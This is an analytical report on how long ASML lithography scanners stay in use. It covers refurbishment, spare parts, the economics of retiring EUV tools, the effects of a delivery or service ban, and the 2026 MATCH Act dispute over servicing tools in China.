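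Hofman follows one of these machines through three owners. Micron, the American memory maker, bought it in 1996 as a PAS 5500/200, which could print features of 0.35 micrometres, and used it for the critical layers of its best memory chips. As newer machines arrived, Micron moved its PAS 5500s to less demanding layers. After switching to 300 mm wafers, it sold its 200 mm equipment over several years. By 2011, Shafer had left ASML for an investment bank, where he sold the machine to a second chipmaker. ASML later refurbished it and upgraded it to a PAS 5500/275, which prints features of 0.28 micrometres on up to 100 wafers an hour. A third company now uses it to make chips for virtual reality.

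Hofman writes for ASML and so had an incentive to pick a favorable example, but he presents this machine's history as ordinary. He says a leading chipmaker typically uses a new machine for 10 to 15 years, moving it to progressively easier layers, and then sells it to a firm with more modest needs.

Those firms make sensors, radio-frequency chips, photonics, power chips and MEMS (tiny mechanical devices such as the accelerometers in phones). Their products often gain little from smaller features, as with power chips, which have to carry large currents. An old tool that prints coarse features can therefore suit these firms indefinitely.

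The PAS 5500 has some advantages over newer machines. ASML can adapt it to wafers of 3, 4 or 6 inches, to materials other than silicon, and to devices that need patterns aligned on both sides of the wafer. One current use is making lasers for AI data centres. Powers adds that some fabs have weight or height limits that only an older machine can meet. In a company history, ASML (2004) wrote that the PAS 5500/22, of which it made 40 between 1994 and 1997, had already proved valuable for analog chips and MEMS.

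### Keeping spare parts available

Demand alone would not have kept these machines running, because their parts go out of production. Electronics are the biggest problem. A circuit board from 1995 uses chips that nobody has made for years, and the supplier may have closed the production line or gone out of business.

ASML manages this problem for more than 2,000 service parts across the PAS 5500 and two lines of DUV tools, the TWINSCAN XT and NXT. It tracks how fast customers use each part and calculates when the stock will run out. It can take parts from machines that customers have decommissioned, or find a substitute with the same shape, fit and function. When a supplier announces that it will stop making a component, ASML can also place one last large order. If none of this works, it redesigns the part completely. It plans several such redesigns in the coming years, mostly for electronics.

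Owners can also buy a "lifetime extension package" from ASML, in which the company's engineers replace parts or modules before they fail if ASML can no longer guarantee spares for them.

In 2021, Hofman reported that ASML had extended service for the PAS 5500 to 2030 and beyond. ASML now guarantees service until at least 2035, when the oldest machines will be 44 years old. The effort looks fairly small for a company of 44,000 people. ASML's low estimate is that around 20 of them work directly on extending system life, since much of the work overlaps with other programmes.

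ASML supports its TWINSCAN AT systems, an early 300 mm model, less generously. About 200 are still running, and ASML is managing their end of life. It will supply parts for as long as it can and warn owners when it no longer can. These machines are younger than most PAS 5500s, so age evidently doesn't decide which machines ASML supports. A likely reason for the difference is that there are nine times as many PAS 5500s to share the cost of a redesigned part, and the market for them among makers of specialised chips is healthier.

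### How ASML refurbishes a machine

Refurbishment usually moves a machine to a new owner, unlike maintenance, which keeps it running for its present one. ASML has bought back PAS 5500s since 1997 and negotiates each purchase individually.

Once ASML has a used machine, it can recondition the whole machine or harvest its modules. Powers writes that the company buys outdated models to upgrade their modules and use them in newer models that are easier to support. Other harvested parts go to customers whose old machines need repairs. Through this cannibalisation, one retired machine can keep several others working.

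If ASML decides to resell a PAS 5500, workers at its refurbishment factories in Taiwan or the Netherlands take the machine apart completely, clean, inspect and repair each module, and then reassemble it. According to Hofman, ASML may also raise the machine's specifications, turn it into a newer model or convert it to a different wavelength. Since 2009, ASML has built every "new" PAS 5500 this way, around a core bought from a previous owner.

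Before ASML ships a refurbished PAS 5500, it must show that the machine meets its original specifications. The machine comes with a new warranty. For XT and NXT machines, ASML follows a more standardised procedure, with predefined instructions and validated parts. It restores them to an agreed level of performance and applies the same acceptance criteria as for comparable machines. A chipmaker that buys a used machine directly from its owner gets neither these tests nor the warranty, though it presumably pays less.

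The number of machines that go through this process is modest, and it hasn't grown with the fleet.

| Year | Used machines sold by ASML | Share of all machines sold |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 7 | 4% |
| 1999 | 22 | 10% |
| 2004 | 66 | 23% |
| 2005 | 40 | 20% |
| 2010 | 43 | 22% |
| 2011 | 27 | 12% |
| 2015 | 25 | 15% |
| 2016 | 18 | 11% |
| 2024 | 38 | 9% |
| 2025 | 27 | 8% |

ASML sold the most refurbished machines in 2004, when leading chipmakers were moving to 300 mm wafers and had plenty of 200 mm equipment to spare. Sales had fallen to 18 machines by 2016, according to ASML. In 2023, Powers put the typical rate at around 30 refurbished machines a year, including 20 to 25 PAS 5500s.

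The 27 machines ASML refurbished in 2025 were only about 0.5% of the installed base, so its refurbishment explains little of the 95% survival rate. Most old machines survive because they are maintained in place or pass directly from one owner to another. Refurbishment matters more for the PAS 5500. By 2021, ASML had refurbished and resold well over 500 of them, more than a quarter of all it built.

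Re-use of parts happens on a much larger scale. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* puts the re-use rate at 90% in 2025, up from 88% the year before but short of the company's earlier target of 95%. ASML measures the rate by value, and only for returned parts, so it doesn't show how much of an old machine ends up in another one. The figure doesn't yet include the repair centres in South Korea, China and Wilton in the United States.

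### Whether ASML has refurbished an EUV scanner

As of November 2023, ASML had refurbished only DUV tools. Powers wrote that the company had designed its EUV scanners with modules and common parts so that it could easily refurbish them later.

ASML still appears to offer no refurbished EUV systems. In September 2026, its listed range of refurbished systems consisted of the PAS 5500 and early XT and NXT machines. ASML plans to keep extending the lives of DUV machines through refurbishment, while its plans for EUV describe service and upgrades over a lifetime of more than 20 years.

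ASML reconditions EUV parts. Its repair organisation, which had about 270 staff and cost roughly €50 million in 2025, cleans tin off returned parts, which presumably come from EUV light sources. But as far as outsiders can tell, ASML has not yet taken back a whole EUV scanner, rebuilt it to a stated specification and sold it to someone else.

The simplest explanation for the empty catalogue is that few EUV tools are available to refurbish. Chipmakers want more EUV capacity than ASML can deliver, and an owner who wants a better machine can often buy a field upgrade. The empty catalogue is therefore little evidence of whether refurbishment would work, but it also means that ASML's claim that refurbishment would be easy has not been publicly tested.

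### How far the DUV record applies to EUV scanners

EUV tools have a short service record. According to *ASML smashes sales record after shipping 100th EUV system* (2021), ASML had shipped only about 100 EUV systems by the end of 2020. About three quarters of today's fleet is therefore less than six years old. EUV production scanners have accumulated about 1,400 machine-years in the field, compared with about 81,000 for ASML's whole range. A perfect record so far would be good evidence of how scanners perform in their first few years, but almost no evidence of how they perform at 20 years old.

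ASML assumes a 20-year life for every machine, EUV or DUV, when it estimates the emissions its products will cause over their lives. It bases this figure on service policies, contracts and observed lifetimes. For DUV tools, 20 years is clearly too short. If they had all stopped at that age, only about 69% of the machines sold in the past 30 years would still be active. ASML acknowledges that experience offers limited insight into how long EUV tools last, so its figure for them is mostly based on DUV tools.

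Some of the methods that kept DUV tools in use should also work for EUV scanners. Their electronics will go out of production too, and ASML can deal with this in the same way. There are fewer EUV scanners to share the cost of a redesign, but this is less of an obstacle than the fate of the TWINSCAN AT might suggest. If redesigning a circuit board cost €2 million, the cost per machine would be about €1,100 across 1,800 PAS 5500s and about €5,400 across 370 EUV scanners, a trivial difference for the owner of a machine that costs over €200 million new.

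The EUV mirrors and the tin source have no equivalent in a DUV tool, so experience with the PAS 5500 can't be used to predict how they age.

If ASML's assumption is right, about 150 of the machines it has sold, or roughly 2.5%, are running without its service. They show that an owner can keep at least some DUV tools running with other help, but nobody has shown this for an EUV scanner. EUV scanners also depend far more on regular service than DUV tools do, mainly because of their light source.

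The biggest difference may be the market. When Micron gave up its 200 mm equipment, hundreds of smaller firms could use it. EUV scanners belong to a handful of very large chipmakers. Heise's *Lithography systems* names TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as companies that order from ASML. A maker of sensors or power chips has no use for a machine that prints at 13 nm, and would struggle to house one. An NXE:3800E needs a supply of hydrogen and draws about 1.26 megawatts, compared with 0.17 for a recent immersion DUV tool (which prints through a film of water) and 0.07 for a simple dry one. The PAS 5500 found new owners because it was small, cheap and robust. An EUV scanner is none of these, and export rules would further limit who could buy one.

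Micron's machine last moved from a leading chipmaker to a firm in a different business, and that move has no obvious equivalent yet for EUV tools. One could develop as EUV spreads to more kinds of chips. A second tier of chipmakers may want 7 nm or 5 nm production at a lower price, and a used NXE:3400C would suit them.

Before selling a scanner, a chipmaker can move it from critical layers to easier ones. It can put its NXE:3800Es on the most demanding EUV layers and use its older scanners for the rest, much as Micron did with its PAS 5500s. It can also keep making an older generation of chips on the machines it bought for them. An EUV scanner could stay useful to its first owner for at least the first 10 to 15 years, about as long as leading chipmakers have typically kept a DUV tool.

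## When a chipmaker retires a scanner

Most leading chipmakers spread the cost of a machine over five to eight years in their accounts, but keep using it well after that. When they retire a scanner depends on its economic life, the period during which running it is worth more to its owner than selling, replacing or scrapping it.

### How long the accounts allow

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, writes off machinery in equal yearly amounts over five years, according to its *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*. The Korean memory maker SK hynix uses 5 to 15 years, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026). Samsung has long used five years, and Micron five to seven. These periods cover machinery in general, so they don't show what any company assumes for an EUV scanner.

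In January 2023, Intel lengthened the depreciation period for certain production machinery from five years to eight, though the machines themselves had not changed. It expected this to cut its 2023 depreciation by about $4.2 billion, as Shaver reported for the website Shacknews. Intel recorded $7.8 billion of depreciation that year, down from $11.1 billion in 2022, although the book value of its property, plant and equipment had grown from $81 billion to $97 billion. Intel reviews its estimates at least once a year. It lists the pace of new process generations, changes in equipment technology and the re-use of tools from one generation to the next as factors, but does not list wear.

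A machine often looks most profitable once its owner has fully depreciated it. A new NXE scanner costs about €231 million, so a company that depreciates it evenly over five years deducts about €46 million a year from its profits. The deduction ends in year six. If the scanner still prints as many wafers and they sell at the same price, annual reported profit will then be about €46 million higher.

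The owner has no more cash than before, because it paid for the scanner at the start. Keeping the old scanner still has a cost. If another chipmaker would pay €60 million for it, the owner gives up that money by keeping it.

### The keep-or-retire rule

An owner should keep a scanner for another year if

R − S − E − F > iV + (V − V′)

R is the revenue the owner would lose without the scanner, less the materials and other costs the owner would save. S, E and F are the yearly costs of service, energy and floor space. V is the price the scanner would fetch today, V′ the price it would fetch in a year, and i the interest rate. The right-hand side is the cost of holding the scanner, which is the interest on the money tied up in it plus its expected loss of value. The scanner's original price and book value do not affect the decision.

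An owner whose scanner fails this test should usually sell it. Retirement makes sense only when nobody will pay more for the scanner than its parts are worth. By then V is small and can't fall much further, so the right-hand side is close to zero, and the owner scraps the scanner only if it no longer earns enough to cover its running costs. Even then, an owner who expects it to become profitable again may put it in storage.

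The cost of floor space is the hardest to estimate. It equals what the space would earn in its best alternative use, which can rise from almost nothing to a great deal when a faster scanner comes on sale.

### A worked example

A six-year-old NXE:3600D, rated at 160 wafers an hour, would make 1.4 million passes a year if it ran without a break. Assuming repairs and waiting for wafers halve that, it would make 700,000. (The average in 2022 was more than half a million.) If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, the scanner supports 35,000 finished wafers a year.

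TSMC shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025 and took in NT$3,809 billion, according to its *2026 AGM Minutes* (2026). That is about NT$254,000 per wafer, or roughly €7,200. Wafers that need EUV sell for more than the average, which includes much older products. At €7,200 each, 35,000 wafers bring in about €250 million. Hundreds of other machines work on the same wafers, so the example attributes only a fifth of that revenue, €50 million, to the scanner.

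ASML does not publish its service prices, but its sales give an upper limit on the average per EUV scanner. It sold €8.2 billion of service and upgrades in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. If all of that had been for the 320 or so EUV scanners it had sold by then, the average would have been €26 million per scanner. Much of it was for DUV tools, so €10 million a year per EUV scanner is a reasonable assumption.

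SK hynix's new site at Yongin gives a rough guide to the cost of floor space. The company is spending about $15 billion on five more cleanrooms there, Argus Media reported, or about €2.6 billion each. If a scanner takes up 1% of a cleanroom, its share is €26 million. Spread with interest over ten years, the depreciation period for cleanrooms in TSMC's *2020 Annual Report*, that comes to about €4 million a year.

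Energy costs about €1 million. Used EUV scanners have no public price, so we assume that this one would fetch €60 million today and €50 million in a year. We also assume an interest rate of 8%.

The scanner then earns 50 − 10 − 1 − 4 = €35 million after running costs. Holding it costs €5 million in interest and €10 million in lost value, so the owner is €20 million better off keeping it.

The answer depends mostly on R, the scanner's revenue, which is also the least certain number. If R falls below €30 million, the owner should sell. If there is no buyer and the parts are worth little, the owner should keep running the scanner until R falls below €15 million. In a slump, R can drop to zero even for a scanner in perfect condition, because the fab's other scanners can take over its work.

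### Whether energy alone could justify retirement

ASML measured the NXE:3800E's energy use at 5.5 kWh per wafer pass in 2025, compared with 5.9 kWh in 2024 and a target of 5.1 kWh. Twenty passes use 110 kWh. At an assumed price of €0.10 per kWh, that electricity costs €11, and the wafer sells for about €7,200.

Older models use more energy per pass, mainly because they are slower. If an NXE:3600D drew the same 1.26 megawatts as an NXE:3800E, it would use about 7.9 kWh per pass, which would cost €16 per finished wafer. Scanners also draw power while idle. TechInsights' *EUV Lithography* puts the electricity use of one EUV scanner at up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year, which would cost the €1 million given in the example.

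Replacing the old scanner would save 2.4 kWh on each of 700,000 passes a year, or about €170,000 annually. Interest on the price of the new scanner would be over €18 million a year. Electricity would have to cost about €11 per kWh, more than a hundred times the assumed price, for the saving to cover the interest alone.

A shortage of power could matter more than its price. If a fab were already using all the power its grid connection could supply, a faster scanner would let it process more wafers with the same power. But TechInsights estimates that EUV scanners use only about 11% of a fab's electricity, so the owner could probably find larger savings elsewhere.

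### Why scanners leave a fab today

The most important ordinary reason for retiring a scanner is that the owner wants the space for a faster machine. An NXE:3800E running at half its rated speed would support about 48,000 wafers a year, 13,000 more than the NXE:3600D. With €18 million in interest and an assumed €25 million loss of value, the new scanner would cost about €43 million a year to hold, compared with €15 million for the old one. If other costs are equal, replacement pays when each extra wafer is worth more than about €2,200 to the owner.

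The example credited the scanner with €1,440 per wafer, less than the €2,200 needed to justify replacing it, so this owner would keep it. An owner who could sell every wafer it made, and whose scanners were the bottleneck, would probably exceed €2,200 easily. But that owner should retire the old scanner only if floor space is short, because with an empty bay it would do better to buy the new scanner and keep both.

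Cleanroom floor space is currently valuable. SK hynix has brought the opening of its first Yongin cleanroom forward from May 2027 to February 2027 to secure capacity. TrendForce reported that the company has also ordered EUV equipment worth about 11.95 trillion won ($8 billion) for delivery through December 2027. According to Digital Today, the price includes installation and modification work, so replacing a scanner costs more than the scanner itself.

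Field upgrades give chipmakers less reason to replace an old scanner. ASML carried out so many upgrades for the NXE:3800E in 2025 that a substantial part of its EUV revenue moved from system sales to service and upgrades.

Some scanners become too inaccurate for new products. Overlay is the accuracy with which a scanner lines up one layer with the layer beneath it. If the error is too large, wires miss the contacts they are meant to touch. Each new chip generation has smaller features and allows less error, so a scanner can fall short of the next generation's requirements even if its overlay hasn't worsened. The owner can still use it for easier layers or older chips, so it stays in production, though its R may fall.

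Factory closures are more disruptive, because every machine in the building has to be removed. The owner can move its scanners to another fab, but this requires dismantling and transporting them and means months of lost output. Idle equipment can sometimes return to use. In early 2019, TSMC reversed a write-down of about NT$301 million after putting some idle machinery back into use.

Apart from irreparable damage, all these causes depend on the owner having something better to do with its money or floor space.

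### What changes when new scanners stop coming

A ban on new deliveries would remove the main reason to clear a bay, because the owner could no longer install an NXE:3800E there. The space would be worth only what other equipment could earn in it, and that equipment would be used less in a fab with fewer EUV scanners.

The scanner's output would also become more valuable if demand for advanced chips stayed strong. Suppose each finished wafer was now worth half its price to the owner, because the fab couldn't make it without this scanner. Suppose also that service cost twice as much and the scanner's resale value had risen to €200 million.

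| € million a year | New scanners available | After a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue credited to the scanner | 50 | 126 |
| Service | −10 | −20 |
| Energy | −1 | −1 |
| Floor space | −4 | −4 |
| Interest on resale value | −5 | −16 |
| Expected fall in resale value | −10 | −10 |
| Gain from keeping it another year | 20 | 75 |

The owner would now keep the scanner until service cost about €95 million a year. Large repairs would also make sense, since a €200 million repair that restored a failed scanner would pay for itself in about two years.

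A higher resale value makes keeping a scanner more expensive, so some owners would sell. But a buyer who paid €200 million for one would intend to use it. Sales would move scanners to the chipmakers who could earn the most from them, without taking any out of production.

A long public negotiation over a ban could stop voluntary retirements well before any treaty took effect. If owners expected a scanner worth €60 million today to be worth €150 million after the ban, rather than to lose value, the expected €90 million gain would make it worth keeping even if it printed nothing for a year.

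There are two important exceptions. The first is an agreement that also limits chip production, as MIRI's does. Fabs might then have more scanners than they needed to make the wafers they were allowed. R would be low for the least productive scanners, and their owners would have little reason to keep them running. The second is a shortage of spare parts. A scanner that could supply parts to keep two others running might be worth more in pieces than whole, and high wafer prices would raise the value of the parts as well as the whole scanner.

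Otherwise, a ban would eliminate most retirements that owners choose and leave the ones caused by damage they can't repair.

### Evidence from cars and power plants

Nobody has tested what owners do when deliveries of a machine much like an EUV scanner stop, but economists have studied a similar situation with cars. In 1982, Howard Gruenspecht argued that stricter standards for new cars could delay the scrapping of old ones. The standards raise the price of new cars, so more people buy used ones. Used cars then become more valuable, and owners repair cars they would otherwise have scrapped.

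Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, measured how strong this effect is in the United States. When the price of gasoline rises, inefficient used cars lose value compared with efficient ones. They used these shifts, together with data on registrations and used-car prices, to estimate how scrapping responds to a car's value. They found an elasticity of −0.7, meaning a 1% rise in value reduces the scrapping rate by about 0.7%. In their model of fuel economy standards, 13–16% of the expected fuel savings were lost because older cars stayed on the road.

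If scanners responded in the same way, doubling their resale value would cut the retirement rate by 38%, and the rise from €60 million to €200 million in the example would cut it by 57%. These figures extrapolate well beyond the moderate changes in car prices behind the original estimate, so only the direction of the effect is at all reliable. They also suggest that scarcity delays retirement but does not prevent it.

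Cuba came closer to a ban, with few new cars reaching private owners for decades after the 1959 revolution. American cars from the 1950s are still on the road there, many with engines from other makes. These cars can make the whole generation seem more durable than it was, because the ones that didn't survive are no longer there to be counted.

Power plants are a second example, because the US Clean Air Act set stricter limits for new plants than for existing ones. The owner of an old coal plant could avoid the cost of modern pollution controls as long as the plant had no major modifications, which was a reason to keep it running. Many plants from the 1950s and 1960s ran for about half a century. This fits the argument, but it is weaker evidence than the car study because cheap coal and slow growth in demand also kept old plants open.

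The exemption gave some owners of old plants a reason to avoid improving them, since a major modification could bring a plant under the new rules. If an EUV cap counted a heavily upgraded scanner as a new one, chipmakers might likewise keep their old scanners running without upgrades.

Both comparisons have limits. Fuel standards and pollution rules made new cars and plants more expensive, but people could still buy them. A ban on deliveries would leave chipmakers with no new scanners at any price, so the delay in retirement should be longer for scanners. On the other hand, electricity from an old plant is as good as electricity from a new one, while chips from an old process may lose their appeal if designers find better uses for the scanners that remain.

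EUV scanners differ most from cars and power plants in who can repair them. Thousands of independent garages can fix a car, scrapyards have plenty of parts, and several engineering firms can work on an old power plant. A chipmaker that wants to keep an EUV scanner for another ten years needs ASML. If ASML can't or won't do a repair, the chipmaker can't get it done, however much it is willing to pay.

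## What happens to a scanner when ASML stops servicing it

Without ASML's support, an EUV scanner would probably keep printing for a few months to a few years. There is no public record of anyone running a production EUV scanner for long without ASML, so any estimate has to rely on how quickly the parts wear and what happened when suppliers withdrew from other chip factories.

### What ASML supplies after a sale

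ASML's engineers work inside customers' fabs, where they install scanners, trace faults, replace worn modules and recalibrate the machines afterwards. One of the fullest public lists of such services is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict them in China. The bill defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, overhaul, testing, diagnosis, software updates, training, process adjustments and advice on maintenance, whether in person or remote.

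Spare parts aren't on that list because the bill controls them separately, as exports. An EUV cap would need the same two rules, because engineers can't get light from a scanner without droplet generators, and an owner with a full stock of parts may still be unable to find a fault without engineers.

Much of what ASML provides when it services a scanner is knowledge. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* notes that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter at nanometre accuracy, and describes AI models that predict how such disturbances affect a wafer. ASML's support engineers also use AI to diagnose problems before machines fail. They see faults across several hundred EUV scanners, so they may recognise a problem that is new to one chipmaker.

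ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its sales and 26% more than in 2024. Providing them cost €4.025 billion, which left a gross margin of 51%, close to the company's overall 53%. The business has kept growing, and Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, puts it at €3.29 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

ASML's published sales figures combine repairs and upgrades, but the growth in service revenue hints at the split. The EUV fleet grew by about 18% in 2025, much faster than the DUV fleet. If service revenue had grown only as fast as the EUV fleet, it would have risen by about €1.1 billion. It rose by €1.7 billion, so at least about €550 million of the increase came from upgrades, heavier use of the machines or higher prices. ASML attributes the increase to upgrades, heavier use and the growing fleet. Some customers evidently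 pay more for service when they run their machines harder.

A ban on new EUV scanners would leave ASML with good reason to keep servicing old ones. Service and upgrades brought in €4.2 billion of gross profit in 2025. That wouldn't have covered the company's €4.7 billion of research spending, but ASML would need much less research without new EUV models to sell, and it would still sell DUV tools. Its suppliers are a bigger worry, because Zeiss now makes mirrors for dozens of new scanners a year and might get orders for only a few replacements after a ban. Scanner owners would probably have to pay to keep that production line open.

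### What owners and outside firms can do

Chipmakers' own equipment engineers could probably do the most frequent jobs, such as loading tin, swapping collectors and replacing pumps, if they had the right parts and software. It's unclear from public sources how much of this work they already do.

Outside firms can restore individual parts. Neways refurbishes control cabinets and Rigaku recoats EUV mirrors, but no independent firm seems to offer to service a whole EUV scanner. Some owners of DUV tools run them without ASML's service, though ASML's figure for how many is an assumption.

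An owner might try to deal directly with ASML's suppliers. This would work best for the drive laser, since Trumpf builds it and knows how to repair it. Zeiss could supply a mirror, but fitting and aligning it inside the scanner takes ASML's equipment and software. ASML's light-source subsidiary, Cymer, would presumably stop servicing the scanner too.

Cymer is based in San Diego, which gives the United States legal leverage over ASML's Dutch-made scanners. The MATCH Act would let American officials restrict how foreign toolmakers use essential components that already fall under US jurisdiction. It would cover foreign products with any controlled American content. Germany has similar leverage through Zeiss and Trumpf, so a treaty that regulated service would need at least the Dutch, American and German governments to enforce it.

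### How fast output would fall

Some parts would stop a scanner abruptly, while others would only slow it down.

| Part group | Likely effect of losing support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Droplet generator | light stops once the spares run out | measured life of about a month, for older models |
| Collector | about 20% less output after a year | measured wear, extrapolated |
| Laser, source vessel, stages, pumps, electronics | scanner stops at the first fault the owner can't fix | inference |
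| Software and calibration | accuracy drifts, and restarting after a repair gets harder | inference |
| Projection optics and frames | little change for years | age of the oldest production scanners |

The droplet generator is the most urgent problem. Each one lasts 700 hours, so a scanner needs between 6 and 13 a year, depending on whether the tin keeps flowing between exposures. A chipmaker with 100 scanners would use at least 600 a year. Newer generators may last longer, and a determined owner might learn to clean or rebuild them. An owner that couldn't do either and had three months of spares would lose all its EUV output when they ran out.

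A collector fades more gradually. At the measured rate of wear, it loses about 10% of its reflectivity every 93 days if the source fires half the time. If the loss continues at that rate, the share of light left after t days is

L = 0.9^(t/93)

Less light means slower exposures, but moving and aligning the wafer takes as long as before. Suppose exposure accounts for half the time per wafer when the collector is clean. Throughput, compared with a clean collector, is then

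T = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/L)

This gives 80% after one year and 61% after two. The real decline could be steeper, and nobody has published measurements of a collector left in place that long.

Faults in the other modules are harder to predict. Even with full support, an EUV scanner is unavailable roughly 10% of the time, or 36 days a year. If the average stop lasts a day, the owner would have to deal with 36 stops a year without ASML's help. To keep the scanner running for two years on average, the owner would have to fix 71 of every 72 stops.

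The next table shows the combined effect of these faults and the collector's declining reflectivity, assuming that the owner never runs out of droplet generators and that unfixable faults occur at random.

| Average time until a fault the owner can't fix | Fleet output after 1 year | Fleet output after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 65% | 41% |
| 2 years | 48% | 22% |
| 6 months | 11% | 1% |

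The middle row is a reasonable guess for a large chipmaker with good engineers and a stock of spares. It would do better if it also took parts from other scanners, but a research centre with a single scanner would do much worse.

The experience of two Chinese memory makers suggests that an established factory can survive the loss of some suppliers. When the United States restricted exports to Fujian Jinhua in October 2018, American toolmakers pulled out their engineers. The company had not yet reached mass production, and its project stalled within months. New American rules made toolmakers withdraw staff from YMTC in October 2022, but YMTC already had working production lines and carried on making chips. However, neither company had EUV scanners, and YMTC could still turn to Chinese and other foreign firms for much of its equipment, whereas the owner of an EUV scanner has no second supplier.

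### The campaign against servicing DUV tools in China

ASML has never been allowed to sell EUV scanners to China, so the political fight over service there concerns DUV tools. The most important are immersion machines, and Faisal cites an estimate by the consultancy CTS that Chinese fabs have 343 of them. Chinese engineers have used these machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, by exposing each layer several times, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). This process costs more than EUV and yields fewer good chips.

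The Netherlands began requiring export licences for ASML's more advanced DUV tools in September 2023, and partly revoked a licence covering two models later that year. These measures dealt mainly with new machines. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, then in charge of US export controls, said that Washington was discussing with its allies which equipment in China to stop servicing. Bloomberg reported that August that the Dutch government would probably let some of ASML's licences for service and spare parts expire at the end of the year. ASML still services machines in China.

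As introduced in Congress on 2 April 2026, the MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to adopt controls equivalent to those of the United States, and officials could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days. If an ally didn't comply, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's equipment. Anyone servicing a machine at a listed Chinese facility would need a licence, which officials would refuse as a matter of policy.

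The bill exempts existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run. It would expire after five years, a short time compared with the life of a DUV tool.

The bill's sponsors soon narrowed it, but Freifeld of Reuters reported on 16 April that the scaled-back version still restricted sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. By July, lawmakers were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill along with two measures on AI chips, and Beijing condemned the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

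Support grew in November after a scandal over links between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying for China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson on a growing consensus in Congress for limits on chip exports.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach outside the United States. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December. The Netherlands was also working with Germany, France and the European Commission to block the bill.

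On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the measures to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Negotiators had also softened the service rule, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China but would not be banned outright.

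A licence requirement is effectively a ban if officials routinely refuse applications, and mostly paperwork if they usually grant them. The MATCH Act was not yet law on 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

### Would a service ban weaken China or help it build its own tools?

Supporters of the MATCH Act see service as a weak point that China can't quickly fix. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China can't make its own chips without the machines and parts the bill covers, and probably won't be able to for years. A ban on sales alone would leave more than 300 immersion machines running, while ending service would gradually reduce what they can produce.

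ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects limits on sales to make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, but the argument is plausible for limits on service too. A fab that relies on ASML for service has little reason to buy an unproven Chinese part, and it loses output if it takes apart a working machine. A service ban would give the fab more reason to try Chinese parts and, as its machines failed, less output to lose by taking one apart. Critics quoted by IO+ warn that Chinese chipmakers could dismantle, modify and copy the machines they already have.

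John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor of the bill, replies that Beijing will use the machines to build up its own industry whatever ASML does. China started developing its own EUV tools before any service ban. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced light but had not yet made working chips. A ban can still speed up this work by giving Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers.

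Both sides could be right, because existing machines would start to lose output within months or a few years, whereas a domestic industry would need longer to replace them. A service ban is therefore most useful to a government that wants to slow China down soon and cares less about the 2030s. It is poorly suited to a halt lasting decades, unless the targeted country has also agreed not to build substitutes.

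The cost to ASML is uncertain. The usual estimate is $1–1.5 billion a year in lost service revenue, or at most about $4.4 million for each of the 343 immersion machines. IO+ reports that up to $9 billion of total sales in China could be at risk. China could also retaliate. It adopted decrees in 2026 under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with other countries' sanctions, so ASML might have to violate either American or Chinese law.

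Washington could also hesitate to use its new power. Some observers expect it to grant service licences even under the act, because a large drop in Chinese chip output could raise prices worldwide. The effect on prices would be worse if TSMC's EUV scanners lost service, because much of the world's computing hardware depends on them. A threat to stop servicing them would therefore be hard to believe except in an emergency.

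### The June 2026 dispute over an EUV scanner in China

In June 2026, ASML defended itself against an American accusation partly by pointing to EUV scanners' dependence on service. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied the accusation, saying it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

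ASML also argued that such a machine would be very hard to hide. A scanner is about the size of a school bus and weighs around 180 tonnes. ASML builds few of them and has to service them constantly, so it thinks it close to impossible for anyone to move one, let alone run it, without the company knowing.

American officials published no evidence. The Commerce Department didn't answer Bloomberg's repeated questions, including whether it had proof. Senior officials who spoke anonymously said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith, and pointed to exports of EUV-related equipment, but declined to share what they had because the information was sensitive. ASML also denied those exports. U.S. officials had raised similar suspicions before without producing evidence, and nobody outside the talks could say why the matter had come up again.

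ASML's argument is convincing for a scanner in production. Its customers would notice within hours if one went missing, and whoever took it would need a steady supply of droplet generators, collectors and expert help. The argument is weaker for a machine that somebody only wants to study, because a disassembled scanner needs no service and could travel in many smaller shipments. The public doesn't know what became of the eight oldest EUV machines, though ASML may well know. ASML's denial covers only what ASML itself shipped, so it doesn't rule out a transfer by a previous owner.

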